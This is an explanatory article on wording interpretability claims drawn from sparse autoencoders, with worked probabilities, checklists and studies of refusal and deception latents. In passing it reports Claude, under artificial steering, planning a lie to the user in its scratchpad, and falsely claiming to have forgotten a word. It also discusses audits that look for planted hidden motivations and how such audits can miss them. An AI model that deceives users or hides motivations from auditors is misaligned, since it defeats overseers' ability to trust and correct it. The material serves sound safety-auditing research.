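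A search that finds nothing has no such independent support. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the chance $s$ that it would have found the problem if there was one. Suppose that before the search the probability of a hidden motivation is $\pi$, and that the search never raises a false alarm. After a clean result the probability is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

With an invented starting probability of 10%, this gives:

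| Chance of finding a real problem | Probability of a problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A clean result lowers the probability of a problem only from 10% to 8.6% at the success rate NLAs reached in the auditing game. That success rate comes from one motivation planted in one model, and it could be higher or lower for a problem that arose by itself.

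Repeating a search with the same tool can help if an earlier attempt failed because the auditor happened to ask the wrong question, but every attempt will fail if the concept is missing from the map. Because attempts can share this cause of failure, they are not independent. If they were, and each had a 15% chance of success, 20 attempts would find the problem 96% of the time, but that calculation does not hold for repeated searches with the same tool.

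## How to word a claim that rests on a partial map

A partial map can support many true statements about a model, but researchers' wording often implies more than their experiments showed. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the method behind each one. They found that readers could take about half of the claims as stronger than the method justified.

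They sorted both methods and claims into three levels, which they took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusals, the levels are:

- Association: the activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse. This supports "refusal is decodable from this layer", but not "this layer computes refusal".
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. The change may still fail on new jailbreaks, and the model may have other ways of producing refusals.
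- Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse. Researchers can run a network on the same prompt twice, which doctors can't do with a patient, but they still have to specify what else stays fixed.

The one-half figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings, and when seven language models repeated them, the share of claims rated too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. The ratings also covered only wording, so they do not show that half of the findings are wrong.

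Wording these claims is difficult partly because common verbs have no agreed strength. The study's rating guide puts "encodes" at the strongest level, but the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Reporting the measurement itself is safer, as in "a classifier read X from layer 12 with 90% accuracy".

### Seven claims, from least to most demanding

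The table orders seven common claims roughly by how much evidence they need. The flattery latent and the numbers in the sample sentences are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | A sentence that would be warranted |
|---|---|---|
| A latent exists | Passages that activate it, including random ones | "Latent 812 is active on 0.02% of tokens, most of them in compliments." |
| It means X | Specificity at all strengths, sensitivity on independent text, and attempts to break the description | "Above a value of 2, 94% of its activations are on flattery. It is active on 61% of flattering English passages." |
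| The model uses it | Interventions at ordinary strengths, compared with random and similar latents | "On these prompts, setting it to zero cut flattering replies from 30% to 12%. Random latents had no effect." |
| The map covers a domain | A list of concepts from another source, and a rule for matches fixed in advance | "The map has latents for 45 of the 60 persuasion techniques on our list." |
| The model lacks X | Known coverage of similar concepts, plus probes and tests of behaviour | "We found no latent for flattery in a map that has latents for 54 of 60 similar concepts. A probe at this layer also did no better than chance." |
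| One model differs from another | One dictionary for both models, and a measure of how much results vary between runs | "The latent was active in 3% of the new model's replies and 1% of the old one's, in all four training runs." |
| The whole model is understood | Accurate predictions about new inputs that other people choose | None yet. A narrower one would be "These 40 latents account for 70% of the effect on these prompts." |

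The order is not strict. A claim about coverage, for example, doesn't require any steering experiments.

### From a latent to its meaning

The most common mistake in claiming that a latent exists is to treat a few good examples as typical. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by claiming only that their four hand-picked latents exist and basing wider claims on random samples.

Even a claim that a feature exists should name the SAE it came from, because Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different random seeds can share as few as 30% of their latents. "This SAE has a latent for flattery" is safer than "the model has a flattery feature".

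The usual error in describing what a latent means is to name it after the passages that activate it most. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people can find plausible descriptions this way even for arbitrary directions. In one study they cite, annotators gave the same directions in BERT, an early language model, very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from. Sharkey and colleagues also write that researchers in the field have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions.

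A description becomes more than a hypothesis when it predicts something new. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using it to predict activations on new text, the effects of switching a component off, or unusual cases where the model will fail. They set a higher bar for usefulness. The researchers' method must beat other methods at a real task that they did not choose to favor it.

A latent can also be inactive on text that fits its description, as happens in absorption. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring a latent's sensitivity before claiming that it represents a concept, and using interventions to check whether absorption explains the misses.

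A claim about what a latent means should also name the kind of text researchers tested it on. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined latents in Gemma 2 that seemed to track whether a question can be answered, and found that they worked inconsistently on datasets from other domains. A latent that detects unanswerable questions about a passage might therefore fail on unanswerable questions in mathematics.

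### From meaning to use

Steering can show that a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. If strengthening a latent produces refusals, the latent is sufficient for refusal under those conditions. Testing whether the model needs the latent requires weakening it on prompts the model would otherwise refuse.

A steering result also doesn't show that a behavior has only one representation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along geometrically different directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused. The directions differed more in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for clarification. A researcher who tested only one of these directions and counted refusals could easily mistake it for "the refusal direction."

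Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but may still not be enough. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that an attention head, one of the components of a transformer's attention layers, can matter for behaviour, carry readable information and pass a test of reversing its removal, and still not have the role that researchers assign to it. The paper calls for matched interventional tests before anyone says what such a component means.

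The opposite error is to conclude that the model doesn't use a concept because an intervention had no effect. In *Position*, a May 2026 paper on causal claims, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu note that removing a component may have no effect because the model represents the concept in several places. Such a result supports only the claim that setting this latent to zero did not change the answer.

### Latents for lies, dangerous AI and consciousness

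These distinctions matter most for latents with alarming descriptions. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for treacherous turns, secrecy, biological weapons and self-improving AI. They wrote that the mere existence of such latents should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Representing one of these topics is different from acting on it, just as representing lies is different from telling them.

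The team made a similar point about consciousness. They asked Claude questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and looked for the most active latents, excluding those that were also active when they asked about the weather. The rest included latents for ghosts and souls, being trapped, AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and people insincerely saying "I'm fine" when asked how they are.

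Templeton and colleagues caution that these activations do not imply that Claude has malicious goals or is conscious. Claude might use latents for emotions when it says that it has no emotions, or a latent for harmful AI when it explains that its training made it harmless. One of the latents on their list responds to statements that machines lack consciousness and emotions.

A latent can be active because a topic is relevant, whether the model is asserting something, denying it or describing a fictional character. An SAE has no training signal to separate these cases. The training data for Claude's SAEs also contained no conversations between a human and an assistant, so the descriptions of their latents came from other kinds of text. The same latent could play a different role when Claude talks about itself.

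Steering doesn't remove the ambiguity. With the secrecy latent at five times its maximum, Claude used a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering, to plan a lie to the user. With a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, it alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation. The researchers note that this does not mean Claude would say racist things in normal operation.

A more informative example is a false answer that Claude gave without artificial activation. When the researchers asked it to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't erase part of its input on request. Just before this answer, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Setting that latent to twice its maximum value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. The researchers say they might not have predicted that this latent would be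 involved, so a search limited to latents labelled "deception" could easily have missed it.

To support the claim that a model lied, researchers would need evidence that it had the correct answer available and gave a false one anyway. A latent for deception could add to that evidence if it were active on such answers and inactive in honest discussions of lying. Its activation on a single answer would not be enough.

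### What a search that finds nothing shows

If a researcher searches a map for a concept and finds no latent, the formula for a clean audit in the previous section gives the probability that the model represents the concept anyway. The prior is the probability, before the search, that the model represents the concept, and the map's coverage is the chance that the search would find a latent if it does.

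Suppose the model represents 100 of 200 concepts, so the prior for any one of them is 50%. If the map covers 60% of the represented concepts, it has latents for 60, and a search finds nothing for the other 140. The model still represents 40 of those 140, or 29%. With 10% coverage, the search finds nothing for 190 concepts, and the model represents 90 of them, or 47%, which is only slightly below the prior.

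| Coverage | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% | Prior of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| 60% | 29% | 78% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

For deception, a prior of 50% is much too low. A model that can explain what a lie is and write a convincing villain almost certainly represents deception in some form. If the prior is 99%, failing to find a deception latent in a map with 60% coverage lowers the probability that the model represents deception only to 98%.

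The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The concept has to be as easy to find as the ones used to measure coverage. The 60% figure for Claude comes from London boroughs, and coverage depends strongly on how common a concept is. If an average of 60% combines 95% for common concepts with 25% for rare ones, an even prior falls to 5% for a common concept but only to 43% for a rare one.
- The model has to represent every concept on the list used to measure coverage. If Claude had dedicated features for only 80% of the boroughs, a map with latents for 60% of them would cover 75% of those features, and an even prior would fall to 20% instead of 29%.
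- The search must never find a latent for a concept that the model does not represent. If accidental matches gave it a latent for 20 of the 100 unrepresented concepts, 120 concepts would have no latent, and the model would represent 40 of those, or 33%.

The calculation is even less accurate if someone searches maps of five layers, each with 60% coverage, and reports only a layer where the search found nothing. If the model represents the concept at all five layers and the gaps in the maps are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one map lacks it. The reported absence then lowers a 50% prior that the model represents the concept to only 48%. Finding nothing at any of the five layers would be much stronger evidence, though less so if the concept is rare, because all five maps are then likely to miss it.

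Because of splitting, a large dictionary might have latents for scams, white lies, bluffing at cards and double agents, but none for deception in general. A search for a single deception latent would then fail, even though the map represents much of the concept. If splitting hides half of the 60 latents in the first example, the search finds nothing for 170 concepts, 70 of which (41%) the model represents. Coverage of specific things such as boroughs is therefore a poor guide to coverage of general concepts.

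### A latent that appeared when the data changed

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a case in which a missing latent would have misled researchers. The experiment used Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model in which researchers could already measure a refusal direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. They trained one on the Pile, which is mostly web text and similar material, and the other on real chats.

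The SAE trained on the Pile had no clean latent for refusal. Its closest latent seemed to respond to general mentions of harm, including words such as "bomb". The SAE trained on chats had a latent that was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. It approximated the refusal direction so well that doing better took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Removing this latent's direction from the model stopped refusals slightly more effectively than removing the measured refusal direction.

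The language model was the same in both cases, so the missing latent was a gap in the map, caused by the SAE's training text. The same kind of test could separate the two explanations for Anthropic's frequency threshold. But this result comes from one small model, with one SAE per dataset, so it does not show how often training text causes such gaps.

Sharkey and colleagues list three reasons why a map may have no latent for a concept that researchers want. The SAE's training data may be too narrow, the dictionary may be too small, or the model may not divide up the world as the researchers expect. Failing to find a latent doesn't show which reason applies. A probe on the original activations can help in the first two cases, as the refusal direction did for Qwen.

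No single check can fully rule out that a model has a concept. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Anyone claiming that a model lacks a concept should therefore name the tests that failed to find it.

### Claims about whole models

Comparing two models adds another source of error, because a difference between their maps may come from how the maps were made rather than from the models. The Qwen experiment also included the base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any latent in the chat model's SAE trained on the Pile. Someone who compared only those two maps might conclude that the base model represents refusal and the chat model does not, even though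 the researchers had measured the refusal direction in the chat model.

A shared dictionary avoids part of this problem if it reconstructs both models well. Researchers also need to know how much the comparison changes when they retrain the dictionary with another seed. If two runs on the same model differ as much as the two models do, researchers have not found a difference between the models. They should also check the latent's description on both models, because further training can change which text activates the latent.

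The most demanding claim is that researchers understand a whole model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. The second part is much easier to meet. Someone may know enough to stop one unwanted behaviour and still be unable to predict what the model will do on an unfamiliar prompt, so a claim of understanding should state the goal.

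People often mistake the share of latents with good descriptions for the share of the model they understand. Even if every latent in the GPT-4 dictionary had a perfect description, replacing a single layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction would make the model perform as if it had been trained with 90% less compute. The dictionary would also leave out how the model computes one latent from another.

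### Three overclaims rewritten

*"The model has no deception feature."* This sentence treats a search of one map as a search of the model. With invented numbers, a defensible version would be:

> "We searched one SAE at layer 20, trained on web text, for a latent specific to deception and found none. The same search found latents for 36 of 60 concepts of similar frequency and generality. The result is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception, and the model can explain and write about it."

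*"The deception feature was active, so the model was lying."* The description comes from text about deception, while the conclusion is about the model's own conduct. An honest report would include the comparison that matters:

> "A latent that usually responds to discussions of deception was active during this false answer. It was equally active when the model correctly explained how a fraud worked, so its activity doesn't show whether the model was lying."

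*"Researchers have found 12 million features in Claude."* The number is real, but it counts alive latents in one dictionary. A more accurate sentence is longer:

> "At the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million of an SAE's 33.6 million latents were active at least once in ten million tokens. That count includes any duplicates or fragments of the same feature, and the number of features in the model is unknown."

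The rewritten versions don't rely on words such as "may" or "suggests". Joshi and colleagues, in their study of wording, rated "may encode" at the same level as "encodes" because someone who skims an abstract or cites it in a policy document may remember only "encodes". A claim that states the sample, the comparison and the missing evidence is harder to misread.

### A reporting checklist

Most of the information that readers need to judge such claims fits in a short table.

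| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Layer | The layer, and whether the SAE reads the residual stream, an MLP or attention |
| Data | The text used to train the SAE, the number of tokens, and the text used for testing |
| Dictionary size | The total number of latents |
| Alive latents | Their number, and the size of the sample used to count them |
| L0 | The average number of active latents per token on the test text |
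| Explained variance | The figure on the same text and at the same L0 |
| Effect on loss | The increase itself as well as any percentage recovered, and the equivalent training compute if known |
| Seeds | The number of training runs, and whether the latents in question recur |
| Choice of examples | How many latents and prompts the researchers examined, and how they chose the ones they show |
| Controls | Results for random latents, untrained networks and simple methods such as probes |

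The Qwen study shows why the test text belongs on the list. The SAE trained on the Pile explained 81% of the variance on the Pile but 75% on chats. Using its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.28 on the Pile and 0.50 on chats. A report that gave only the Pile figures would make the SAE look too good to someone who wanted to study a chatbot. The percentage of loss recovered hardly shows the difference, since it fell only from 97% on the Pile to 95% on chats.

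Joshi and colleagues' own checklist has two further items that apply to any method: which other explanations the researchers have not ruled out, and where the claim does not apply. Lin and Liu would add the assumptions behind it. For SAEs, they list four that researchers often leave unstated:

- The dictionary recovers the model's own units.
- Those units do not break down into simpler ones.
- Each one has a single meaning.
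- Together they include every feature that matters for the behaviour.

The claim that a latent exists needs none of the four, but the claim that "the model lacks X" depends heavily on the last.

### Would strict standards stifle exploration?

These proposals respond to real confusion. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a small network carries out the same task. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the field has no standard evaluation, and proposes judging methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and whether people can understand the result.

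Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers, including the two Anthropic studies of the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and found no section devoted to causal assumptions. They also found none in 30 other papers, but the raters read only the titles, abstracts and basic details of those, which would rarely reveal such a section. The ten papers are better evidence, though Lin and Liu selected them by hand.

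Critics reply that formal standards could discourage the open-ended work that a young field depends on. Researchers often notice something odd before they know what it is or how to test it. If they had to measure coverage and train several dictionaries before publishing, some useful observations might never appear. Lin and Liu acknowledge another risk, that researchers may just copy the same list of assumptions into every paper.

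Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that researchers should drop any that prove arbitrary. They draw partly on a biology convention that sets the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Joshi and colleagues write that their own checklist is "not meant to discourage exploratory work".

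This answer is convincing as long as the standards apply only to the wording of a claim, not to the choice of experiments. Researchers who find one strange latent can publish it the same week if they claim only that it exists and explain how they found it. Most of the checklist requires writing down numbers they already have.

Training with several seeds is the main exception, because training a 33.6-million-latent dictionary three times takes three times the compute. A team without that compute can write "one training run" and avoid claims that depend on the latent recurring across runs. This exception shouldn't extend to claims that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous feature, since people may rely on those claims when deciding whether to release the model.
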